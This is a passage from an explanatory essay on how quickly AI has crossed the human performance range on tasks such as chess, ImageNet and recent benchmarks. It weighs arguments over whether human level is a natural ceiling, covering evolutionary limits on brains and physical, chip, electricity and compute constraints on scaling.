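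The StarCraft figure is less certain. Korzekwa (2020) starts the crossing in 1998, when the video game came out, because people who write StarCraft programs told him that even then a program could probably have beaten someone new to the game. The crossing ends in 2018, when AlphaStar beat MaNa, a strong professional but not the best human player, who finished about 13th in that year's circuit. That match used the sequel, StarCraft II, and the result also depends on how fast the program may give commands. For poker, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* starts with a program that was already better than average, so a full crossing would have taken more than 18 years.

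ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into categories, and the test allows five guesses at what each one shows. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people without training tried the task and got between 74 and 89 per cent right, with a median of 81. The top of the human range was a researcher who had practised on several hundred pictures and got 94.9 per cent right. The program AlexNet beat the median beginner in 2012 with 84.7 per cent, and another program beat the researcher in 2015 with 95.5 per cent.

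Three years is much less than thirty, but a single practised researcher is a weak stand-in for the best human. Few people would spend years learning to tell dog breeds apart for a benchmark, the way chess players spend years studying openings. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts a program as superhuman only once its error rate falls to half the human rate, so it puts the crossing at four years, from 2013 to 2017. It also reports that about 6 per cent of ImageNet's labels are wrong, which makes small differences between high scores hard to interpret.

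### Why games may mislead

Most of the long crossing times come from games, which may have similar histories because they are similar problems. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, says that chess, Go, poker and backgammon could easily all be exceptions, though machine translation and driving also seemed to her to be improving gradually. The choice of tasks also matters because fast crossings can be left out. Machines passed people at arithmetic, for example, so quickly that nobody recorded the progress.

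AI may also have crossed the human range slowly in games because of how the programs worked. A traditional chess program searches through possible moves and replies, and the number of positions multiplies with every extra move it looks ahead. Grace estimated that doubling the hardware made such a program only 30 to 60 Elo points stronger. She then estimated the equivalent for people, though she called each step problematic. Doubling brain size is an increase of about seven standard deviations, and brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, so a doubling would raise intelligence by about two standard deviations. That might add 300 Elo points at chess.

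If her estimates are roughly right, a machine that improved with hardware as brains seem to would cross the human range much faster than chess programs did, even if the range were just as wide. Crossing 2,080 points takes between 35 and 70 doublings at the rate for chess programs, and about seven at the rate for brains. With two doublings a year, that would take between 17 and 35 years at the first rate and about three and a half years at the second.

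### Neurons and training compute

The distance from a cat to a person can look small by the same kind of calculation. A cat's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, has about 0.25 billion neurons, and a human's has about 16 billion, or about 65 times as many. If the compute used to train the largest AI models grows fourfold each year, it will grow 64-fold (4 × 4 × 4) in three years, which would cover that distance.

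But this comparison is of hardware. A neuron count is more like the size of a finished model than the compute used to train it, and neither measures ability. Long-finned pilot whales appear to have about twice as many cortical neurons as people, but they have not developed technology. An AI developer could also use 64 times the compute with a poor method or poor data and see little improvement.

The same arithmetic gives a far too short time for crossing the human range. The largest brain in Alexander's sample was about 1.4 times the size of the smallest, and compute growing fourfold a year covers a factor of 1.4 in about three months. Chess programs took 49 years to get from beginner to world champion level, and computers became far more than 1.4 times as powerful in that time. So the neuron comparison makes it implausible that hardware alone would hold AI between a cat and a human for long,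 but we can't use it to predict when AI will cross the human range on any task.

### Three recent benchmarks

AI scores on some newer tests have risen much faster than chess ratings did, but it is harder to say how people would score on them.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions from many academic disciplines. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) reported a best AI score of 8 per cent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) gives 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, which may account for some of the gain. An untrained adult would presumably score close to zero. The top of the human range is unclear, because a specialist might do well in one field and badly in the rest. A score of 74 per cent is probably higher than any single person could get, but it may not be higher than a group of specialists could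 get if each answered the questions in their own subject.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve all of the puzzles and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the scoring, which compares the number of actions the machine takes with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is h actions and the machine takes a, its score for the level is (h/a)². A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25 per cent of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. A low score can come from solving levels in many more actions than the baseline, as well as from failing them.

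OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, it scored 99 per cent and beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, according to an ARC Prize post quoted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on the adapted one, as quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). If GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on every level, it would have taken about 19 per cent more actions than the human baseline.

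The baseline is an "upper-median" human count, so it represents someone somewhat better than typical, but not the best human. A score of 100 per cent therefore puts a machine at least well inside the human range. It doesn't measure whether the machine is better than the best human, because the score for an environment is capped at 100.

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as the one a human professional delivered. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) found that the best agent managed 2.5 per cent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent. Most untrained adults would probably score near zero. An equally good professional in the same field should match or beat the original work about half the time or more, so a perfect score is the wrong benchmark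 for human level. But no single freelancer could do every kind of project on the list, and nobody seems to have measured how well the best one would do.

None of the three gives a proper crossing time, because nobody had established the top of the human range before the machines got close to it. The three do show large gains over periods of eight months to two years.

### The argument after language models

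Language models revived the dispute over Yudkowsky's drawing. If GPT-2, from 2019, was roughly at the level of a chimpanzee and GPT-4, from 2023, was somewhat above a dull person, the drawing seems to imply that a model at Einstein's level should have followed within a year or so, but none did. In 2025 a critic wrote that the chart had been "completely wrong". Yudkowsky conceded part of the point, writing that he had underestimated the distance "at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he added that AI had still spent less than 7 per cent of its 75-year history, or about five years, in the range, and that models had arguably reached the dull person's level only in 2024.

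His defenders thought he had conceded too much. They read the 2008 essay as a claim about how far intelligence could exceed Einstein's, not a prediction of dates. Some also argued that a model trained on the internet reaches ordinary human ability quickly because ordinary human writing is plentiful, and then needs much more work to go further. Another suggestion was that language models make up for mediocre intelligence with enormous knowledge. Either explanation would attribute the slow progress to how language models work rather than to the distance between two brains.

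The critics answered that people at the time had expected the crossing to take days, weeks or months, and that a theory that fits every speed predicts nothing. They seem to be right about this. A sudden jump differs from several years of visible improvement, during which companies can sell the intermediate models and governments can react to them. And if the crossing time depends so much on the training method, anatomy was never a good guide to it.

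But a crossing of a few years is also much shorter than the decades Grace found in games. In mathematics, the models that Yudkowsky placed at the dull person's level date from 2024, and by November 2026 AI was proving famous open problems. The human range in mathematics is about as wide as in any task, yet AI crossed it in between two and three years, about as long as it took on ImageNet.

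## Whether human level is a natural stopping point

Machines have gone past the best humans at chess and Go, but on many other tasks they are still inside the human range. A particular obstacle, such as a shortage of electricity, could keep them there, or human level could be a natural place for progress to stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sees no reason to expect a natural stopping point. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he compared AI progress to a railway line on which human-level intelligence is one station and superhuman intelligence is the next, a short distance further along. He wrote that "the train might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station", and thought it would probably go straight through.

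In a TED talk excerpted on the website of CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, Bostrom drew the scale much as Yudkowsky had, with a "village idiot" just below the physicist Ed Witten and a mouse far below them both. He expected AI to pass from the village idiot to Witten in a few moments. That looks wrong now, since even the fastest recorded crossings of the human range have taken years. But Bostrom could be wrong about the speed and still be right that AI will continue past human level.

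### What limited the human brain

Natural selection produced the human brain under limits that mostly don't apply to machines. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay replying to Kevin Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, describes many of them. The human brain already uses 15 to 20 per cent of the body's calories, and it has to get rid of heat. A baby's head has to fit through the pelvis of a mother who walks upright. Smaller, more tightly packed neurons seem to handle complex information better because signals have less far to travel, but neurons in the human cortex are already close to the size at which membrane channels opening at random would set off false signals.

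Signals take longer to cross a larger brain, because nerve fibres are slow and the distances are greater. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, a signal takes over 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's. A chip doesn't have to be born or fed, and its signals travel far faster than a nerve's. Chips have physical limits too, but there is no obvious reason for those to match the limits on a primate. Evolution also worked by making small changes to an inherited design, and every intermediate animal had to survive and breed, whereas engineers can start again with a new design.

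Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, groups the constraints on people under time, computation and communication. People have to learn everything they know in less than a million hours. Each person has one brain of fixed capacity and can't copy its contents into anyone else's. Machines largely escape these limits. OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens. A person talking at 150 words a minute would need about 5,000 years to say that much. Developers can also add more computers, or copy what one system has learned directly into another. Griffiths gives the Rubik's cube as an example. Computers have found a shortest solution from every position, never more than 20 moves, and keep the solutions in an enormous table. The fastest people take about 50 moves, because they need a method they can remember.

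Griffiths thinks people's limits are the reason they learn from a few examples, break problems into parts and teach one another. He doesn't conclude that machines will be better at everything, because a machine with plenty of data is under less pressure to learn efficiently and could turn out weaker than people where data is scarce.

Bostrom draws a bolder conclusion from our evolutionary history, calling humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" in *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session. He said we fill that role because we got there first. Brains improved over millions of years and civilisation took only thousands, so the first species clever enough to start a civilisation would have done so before evolution could make it much cleverer. This is a good reason to doubt that we are at a maximum, but "stupidest possible"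 is too strong. People with brains about as large as ours lived for more than a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, so we may be some way above the minimum.

### Whether evolution had reached diminishing returns

The essay on organic lunches quotes Kelly asking "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" The best case that humans are the limit starts from how useful intelligence has been. If a little more of it would have helped our ancestors a great deal, selection should have supplied it. Perhaps it didn't because they had reached the point where extra intelligence was hardly worth having. Elephants and whales may support this, since their bodies have room for far larger brains than ours, yet their neuron counts are within about a factor of ten of ours.

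But selection weighs benefits against costs, and a brain can stop growing because the costs are high. Suppose a brain of capacity x adds B ln x to its owner's expected number of surviving children, and subtracts kx through the food it needs and the dangerous births it causes. The returns diminish throughout, because every doubling of capacity adds the same benefit and each doubling takes twice as much new capacity as the last. Selection favours a larger brain as long as the benefit of a little more capacity, B/x, exceeds its cost, k. It stops at

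x = B / k

If brain capacity took 100 times fewer resources, the best brain would be 100 times larger, even with the same diminishing returns. The point where evolution stopped therefore depends on the resources brain tissue needs as well as on the value of intelligence, and AI developers face different costs. The model still partly supports Kelly, because the larger brain gains only the benefit of six or seven doublings, so extra capacity may add less than its size suggests.

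Natural selection may also have favoured other traits over intelligence. People live in groups, and according to the essay, an individual may do better by being likeable and borrowing other people's ideas than by having their own. Hoel objects that improving one mental ability tends to harm another, as in savants who are brilliant at one thing and struggle with everyday life. But people who are good at one mental task are usually good at others, and some savants function well, which would be surprising if every gain caused a loss elsewhere. Brains also do a lot of work that only animals need, and a machine could drop all of it before having to trade one useful ability for another.

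In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles argues that no naturally evolved species, here or on any other planet, could become much cleverer than we are. He thinks natural selection stopped favouring cleverer individuals once language and shared ideas let people cooperate in groups of thousands. Even if he is right, this limit exists because selection for intelligence ended, whereas AI companies deliberately select for it by keeping the models that do best on their tests.

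Language also complicates the popular argument that, because humans are so far above chimpanzees, there must be a lot of room above humans. If most of that gap comes from language, which let knowledge build up over generations, it may have been a single gain that nobody can repeat. AI might then become cleverer than people without becoming incomprehensible to them. This is a fair point about how much room there is above us, but language passes knowledge between people slowly, and much gets lost. Machines that can copy what they have learned, as Griffiths describes, have a better way to pass on knowledge than the one that put us ahead.

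### Google DeepMind's search for a ceiling

In April 2025 Google DeepMind listed "no human ceiling" as a working assumption in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, its plan for preventing severe harm from AI. A safety plan has to prepare for any serious possibility, so the company could reasonably adopt this assumption without being sure of it.

The paper supports this view with three claims. Machines are already superhuman at several tasks, including shogi, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. AI systems are also becoming more general, so superhuman ability should spread to more tasks. Finally, the researchers know of no principled argument that improvement would stop when AI matches the best humans.

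Most of the superhuman systems had a source of correct answers that didn't depend on human judgement. The rules of shogi determine who has won, and AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had measured in laboratories. A ceiling could still exist on tasks where human judgement is the only guide, such as writing a novel. The paper's example of AI becoming more general was OpenAI's o1, which placed among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the Mathematical Olympiad. The evidence has grown stronger since then, as AI has now proved famous open problems.

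The paper calls its evidence for the remaining claim "somewhat anecdotal". The researchers searched for a principled argument that AI would stop at human level and found none, though they accept that one may exist. How much this shows depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find. Let p be the probability of a human ceiling before the search, and d the chance that the search would turn up a good argument if the ceiling were real. If the search finds nothing, and would always find nothing when there is no ceiling, the probability becomes

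p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If the probability starts at 20 per cent, a failed search lowers it to 11 per cent if the search had an even chance of success, to 2 per cent if it had a 90 per cent chance, and only to 18 per cent if it had a 10 per cent chance.

There are reasons to think that d is fairly high. The question is decades old, many able people would like to show that AI will stop, and a simple proof from physics or mathematics would be hard to miss. But technologies often level off without any principled reason. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s because flying faster burns too much fuel, although no law of physics prevents it. Searching for principled arguments would not reveal a limit of that kind. The failed search is therefore decent evidence that no barrier exists in principle, but only weak evidence that progress won't level off in practice. Shane Legg, who co-founded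 the company and co-wrote the paper, was less guarded on Google DeepMind's podcast, where he said that human intelligence was "absolutely not" the upper limit.

The paper adds that automating present human abilities and running them at much larger scale and speed could achieve things that people can't. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, warns that speed alone is not intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. His point holds for dogs, but a thousand copies of a good chemist working day and night would do the work of a research institute.

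### How human makers could set the limit

Human level is the highest level of general intelligence that anyone knows to be possible. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues from the field's record that researchers will probably overcome whatever obstacles remain. Programs struggled for decades to tell pictures of cats from pictures of cars, until AlexNet's breakthrough in 2012. In 2019 they struggled to write coherently, and a year later GPT-3 could produce convincing news articles. This record is good reason not to treat a model's latest failure as permanent. But researchers knew these problems could be solved, because people could already recognise cats and write articles. They often don't know whether the problems beyond human level have a solution.

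The best general argument for a human ceiling is that people make the machines. It explains why the limit would be near human level and not somewhere else. If Martians were building AI, the same reasoning would predict a slowdown near Martian level. People write most of the text that language models learn from, so the models may end up only imitating them. People also set the goals, and a client who can't tell an excellent legal brief from a good one won't pay extra for the excellent one. They build the tests, and an answer better than the human answer key gets no credit. They have done most of the research, and may be unable to design a mind much better than their own.

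Parts of the argument that human level is a natural stopping point are weak. Programmers have built chess programs that beat every human player, so designers don't need to have the ability they are trying to create. A test that can't measure superhuman performance may hide progress without preventing it. Human judgement is a more serious limit when developers use it as the score in training, because training can't reward an improvement that the judges can't see.

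The makers are also a large group rather than one clever human. Millions of people wrote the text, specialists in many fields wrote the tests, and thousands of people did the research together. A machine that stopped improving near its makers' level might therefore equal the best specialist in every subject at once, much like the AGI that Hassabis describes.

### How narrow the target is

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, does not think human intelligence is special. Any machine has to obey the laws of physics, but he expects those laws to let electronics do more than brains can. Complex systems can also have limits that nobody has derived from physics. For example, primates with larger brains tend to live in larger groups, and the pattern suggests that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Walsh thinks intelligence may have a limit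 of this sort. He sees no reason to think we are close to it, but little reason to think it must be far above us. Although he was arguing against a runaway explosion of intelligence, he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

If the limit on machine ability could be anywhere, it may seem unlikely to fall within the human range, which looks narrow compared with the whole scale. How unlikely depends on the prior, the probabilities someone assigns to different stopping points before looking at the evidence.

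Once a machine reaches the bottom of the human range on a task, we can measure its further progress in doublings of computing power. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that computing power can't keep doubling every 18 months beyond 2250. That leaves about 150 doublings. If the machine is equally likely to stop at any of them, and the human range is w doublings wide, its chance of stopping inside the range is w/150. By Grace's rough figures, the human range in chess is about seven doublings wide if machines improve with hardware as brains seem to, and between 35 and 70 if they improve as traditional chess programs did.

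A different prior gives half the probability to limits tied to humans, such as dependence on human data, and assumes that these always stop the machine inside the human range. It spreads the other half evenly as before, so the chance of stopping in that range becomes 1/2 + w/300. If half of the limits tied to humans instead fall just above the best human, the chance is 1/4 + w/300.

| Width of the human range | Even spread | Half on limits tied to humans | Milder version |
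|---|---|---|---|
| 7 doublings | 5% | 52% | 27% |
| 35 doublings | 23% | 62% | 37% |
| 70 doublings | 47% | 73% | 48% |

If the range from a cat to a clever human is narrow and the probability is spread evenly, stopping inside that range would indeed be a coincidence. Giving half the probability to limits tied to humans makes stopping there about ten times as likely. A wide range also makes it much more likely, although stopping at the human ceiling is less likely than stopping somewhere in the range. Under the even spread, the chance of stopping in a band of two doublings around the best human is just over 1 per cent.

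Spreading the probability evenly over doublings of computing power is also an assumption that affects the result. Spreading it evenly over amounts of computing power instead would put almost all of it in the last few doublings and practically none in the human range. But if money runs out long before physical limits are reached, and only 30 doublings are affordable, a range of seven doublings takes up 23 per cent of the scale.

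Progress within the human range does little to settle whether machines will stop near human level. When a machine is halfway through a range of seven doublings, the even spread gives it a 2 per cent chance of stopping before the top. But if the limits tied to humans all lie at the top of the range, the second prior still gives a chance of 52 per cent. A machine is evidence against those limits only if it passes the best human on a task where they should apply. A chess program that never learned from people is weak evidence against them. A language model that learned from human writing and went on to prove famous open problems is much better evidence, at least for mathematics.

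## Limits set by physics, chips and electricity

A physical limit near human level would be a coincidence, because physics has less to do with people than any other proposed obstacle. Some physical limits are ultimate and hold for any computer anyone could ever build. Others are practical, such as a long wait for a grid connection, and depend on what engineers can make and what companies will pay for.

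### The heat from erasing a bit

Most of a computer's heat is waste that better engineering could reduce, but some of it is unavoidable. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, releases heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The bound exists because the laws of physics never turn two different states of the world into the same state. When a computer resets a bit to 0, whatever it held before, the difference between the two cases has to go somewhere, and it goes into the random motion of molecules.

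Landauer's bound applies only to operations that lose information. Flipping a bit loses nothing, because a second flip restores it, but AND turns two bits into one, and the original two can't always be recovered from the result. Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that the mathematician John von Neumann had speculated that every operation must dissipate kT ln 2 of energy, which proved to be wrong. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps are enough for any computation. A computer could therefore, in principle, give off no heat, but every real computer makes errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, which does give off heat.

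### The ultimate laptop and the end of Moore's law

Lloyd also calculated the limits of a computer that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. In quantum mechanics, a system's energy limits how fast it can change. A computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. By Einstein's E = mc², a kilogram of matter holds about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the limit is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

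This "ultimate laptop" would have to turn all of its matter into energy and run at about a billion degrees. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion and says packaging alone makes such a machine unlikely. Even at a very low error rate, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. A kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus would be easier to handle and could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

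Computers in 2000 performed about 10¹⁰ operations a second, 40 powers of ten below the ultimate laptop. Lloyd calculated that they would close the gap in 250 years if computing power kept doubling about every two years, as Moore's law describes. He thought the doubling was highly unlikely to last that long, since Moore's law is "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature".

Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), calculated a later date from the limits of the whole universe. Its expansion is accelerating, so distant matter will eventually recede faster than light, out of reach of any machine. They estimated that a civilisation could collect at most 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. An accelerating universe also has a lowest possible temperature, which sets a minimum energy for handling each bit. Dividing the total energy by that minimum gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the entire future.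 This is about 2³⁹⁹, so a civilisation that started with a single bit would reach the limit after 399 doublings. At 18 months each, those doublings would take just under 600 years, so Moore's law must end by about 2600.

The 350 years between the two dates matter little, because both limits are extremely loose. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) distinguishes loose limits from tight ones and describes how engineers got around several limits that had once looked fundamental. He also warns that persistent trouble with a new technology may indicate a limit nobody has identified yet. Chip makers will almost certainly run into some other obstacle long before 2250, but we can't predict which one from the ultimate limits.

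### Brains compared with chips

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which proves that human-level ability is possible on very little power. How much the brain computes is much less certain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, used four methods to estimate it. The most direct counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to model the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for the whole brain.

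Another method takes the computing needed for a job that both computers and a piece of the nervous system can do, such as part of the retina's work, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third divides the brain's power by Landauer's bound to get a maximum. The last starts from how much information brain cells can send one another. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to do what a brain does (summarized in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*). This assumes that someone has written the right software, which may be the harder part.

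The brain uses far more energy than Landauer's bound requires. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, it uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, about seven million times the minimum for erasing one bit. An ordinary arithmetic operation on a chip erases many bits, so operations and bit erasures aren't quite comparable, but even at a thousand bits per operation, the brain would still use about seven thousand times the minimum.

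Chips are even further away. The H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision, roughly the same as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* puts the chip's power use at 700 watts, or 1,700 with its share of the supporting hardware and cooling. The brain therefore does 35 to 85 times as much arithmetic per watt.

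Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing hardware at Colossus 2, a data centre owned by SpaceXAI, has a power capacity of about 946 megawatts, enough for 47 million brains at 20 watts each. Such estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In separate data, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s from July 2026. How many brains that computing power equals depends almost entirely on which of Carlsmith's figures is right.

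| Operations per second in one brain | Brains matched by Colossus 2's arithmetic | Brains its electricity could run |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 110 million | 47 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.1 million | 47 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 11,000 | 47 million |

If the lowest estimate is right, chips are already more efficient than brains.

None of these figures measures ability. Einstein's brain ran on about 20 watts, as does a dull person's, and a pocket calculator is better than either at long division while using a tiny fraction of a watt. A data centre that uses as much electricity as 47 million brains may run software that can't do the work of one person. The comparison also leaves out training, which developers do once for all copies of a model, while each person has to learn over a lifetime.

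One argument for a ceiling is that chips waste so much energy compared with brains that superintelligence on present hardware would be impractical. Colossus 2 uses about 860 watts for each H100's worth of computing. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one brain's worth of arithmetic costs about nine cents an hour on the central estimate and $8.60 on the highest. Chips and buildings add a good deal to this. Even so, inefficiency on this scale seems to add expense rather than make superintelligence impractical. The electricity cost is also falling, since the energy efficiency of AI chips rose by a factor of about 1.28 a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, chips would close a 43-fold gap with the brain in about 15 years.

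### A forecast for 2030

Practical limits will matter much sooner than ultimate ones. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. They estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Supply available by 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
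| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?", a 2024 report from Epoch AI, concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would likely be feasible by 2030. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so such a run would be 10,000 times larger, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The report projected that power would run short first, then chips.

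The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times larger. But Sevilla and colleagues expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long, which together cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so the difficulty is mostly in delivering 6 gigawatts to a few places.

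Latency limits how large a training run can be. A model learns in steps, and in each step data must pass through every layer of the network and corrections must pass back. This takes a minimum time however many chips are available. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra data hardly improves the correction. A large enough model would therefore need more steps than fit into a training run of reasonable length. Even the lowest estimate of this limit is above the highest one for power, and faster connections or a different network design would raise the limit. Of the four limits, only the supply of data has any special connection to humans, because it depends partly on how much people have written.

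### The forecast compared with 2026

By November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had overtaken Colossus 2 with about 1,037 megawatts, reaching the bottom of the forecast range for a single site about four years early. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, and that the largest in March 2025 needed 300 megawatts. Continuing that trend for 20 months gives about 950 megawatts, close to the New Carlisle figure. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. The same trend would give about 2,700 by then, so growth at single sites may be starting to slow.

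Chip production is growing quickly, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100 chips in January 2026. If that stock also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach nearly 600 million by January 2030. The forecast's central case of 100 million chips for a single training run would then use about a sixth of the world's supply, a large share for one company but not an absurd one.

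The electricity grid is a harder problem to solve. The International Energy Agency said in November 2026 that slow grid connections were holding back the growth of data centres, along with shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (the step that joins processors to their memory). Sevilla and colleagues had identified packaging and memory as bottlenecks two years earlier.

Some developers plan to avoid the queue by supplying their own power. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the largest proposals are for campuses of several gigawatts with their own off-grid supply. Construction also takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated one to three years for very large data centres, but four or five for Meta's Hyperion site, with an opening in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's more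 recent data gives an earlier projected completion date for Hyperion, 2028.

Money may run short before electricity does. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once it does, they will have to borrow, draw on savings or raise money from investors, who can quickly change their minds.

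### How much computing power recent models used

These limits would matter most if better AI required ever larger training runs. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence that it often doesn't. He disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the initial training. A reply there points out that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers only "most" models.

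A training run of 10²⁶ operations is only five times the size of GPT-4's. If the largest runs had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, they would have been about 180 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2026. Kaplan's explanation is that most of the recent growth in ability has come from better algorithms. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish said much the same and thought outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power Claude needed.

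Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 to o3's 149. The differences come largely from reinforcement learning. The tests used varying setups, however, so small gaps in the scores don't mean much.

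This weakens the argument that a shortage of computing power will cap ability. Suppose a model's ability depends on A × C, where C is the number of operations in training and A is how efficiently the algorithms use them. If C stopped growing at 10²⁶ and A doubled every year, then after five years a new model would perform as if it had used 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations with today's algorithms. C could also grow much further. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which Sevilla and colleagues thought feasible by 2030, would be 2,000 times as large as the runs that trained most of the 2026 Claude models.

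But A and C are not fully independent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If training runs stopped growing, progress from such algorithms would slow too. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small given how companies are likely to measure their progress, but the companies haven't published the data that would settle it.

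Finding better algorithms also takes computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Even if the company's training runs are modest, its experiments and its service to customers use a lot of compute. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A shortage would therefore still slow progress, though how much depends on the returns to research.

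### What a shortage would limit

*Slowdown After 2028*, the gloomiest forecast about computing power, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after about 2027 to 2029, so that repeating the roughly six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. If AI hasn't reached the crucial abilities before the slowdown, reaching them could take decades. This version of the argument best supports the view that AI will stay between a cat and a clever human, since a slowdown at the right moment could leave machines inside the human range on many tasks for a long time.

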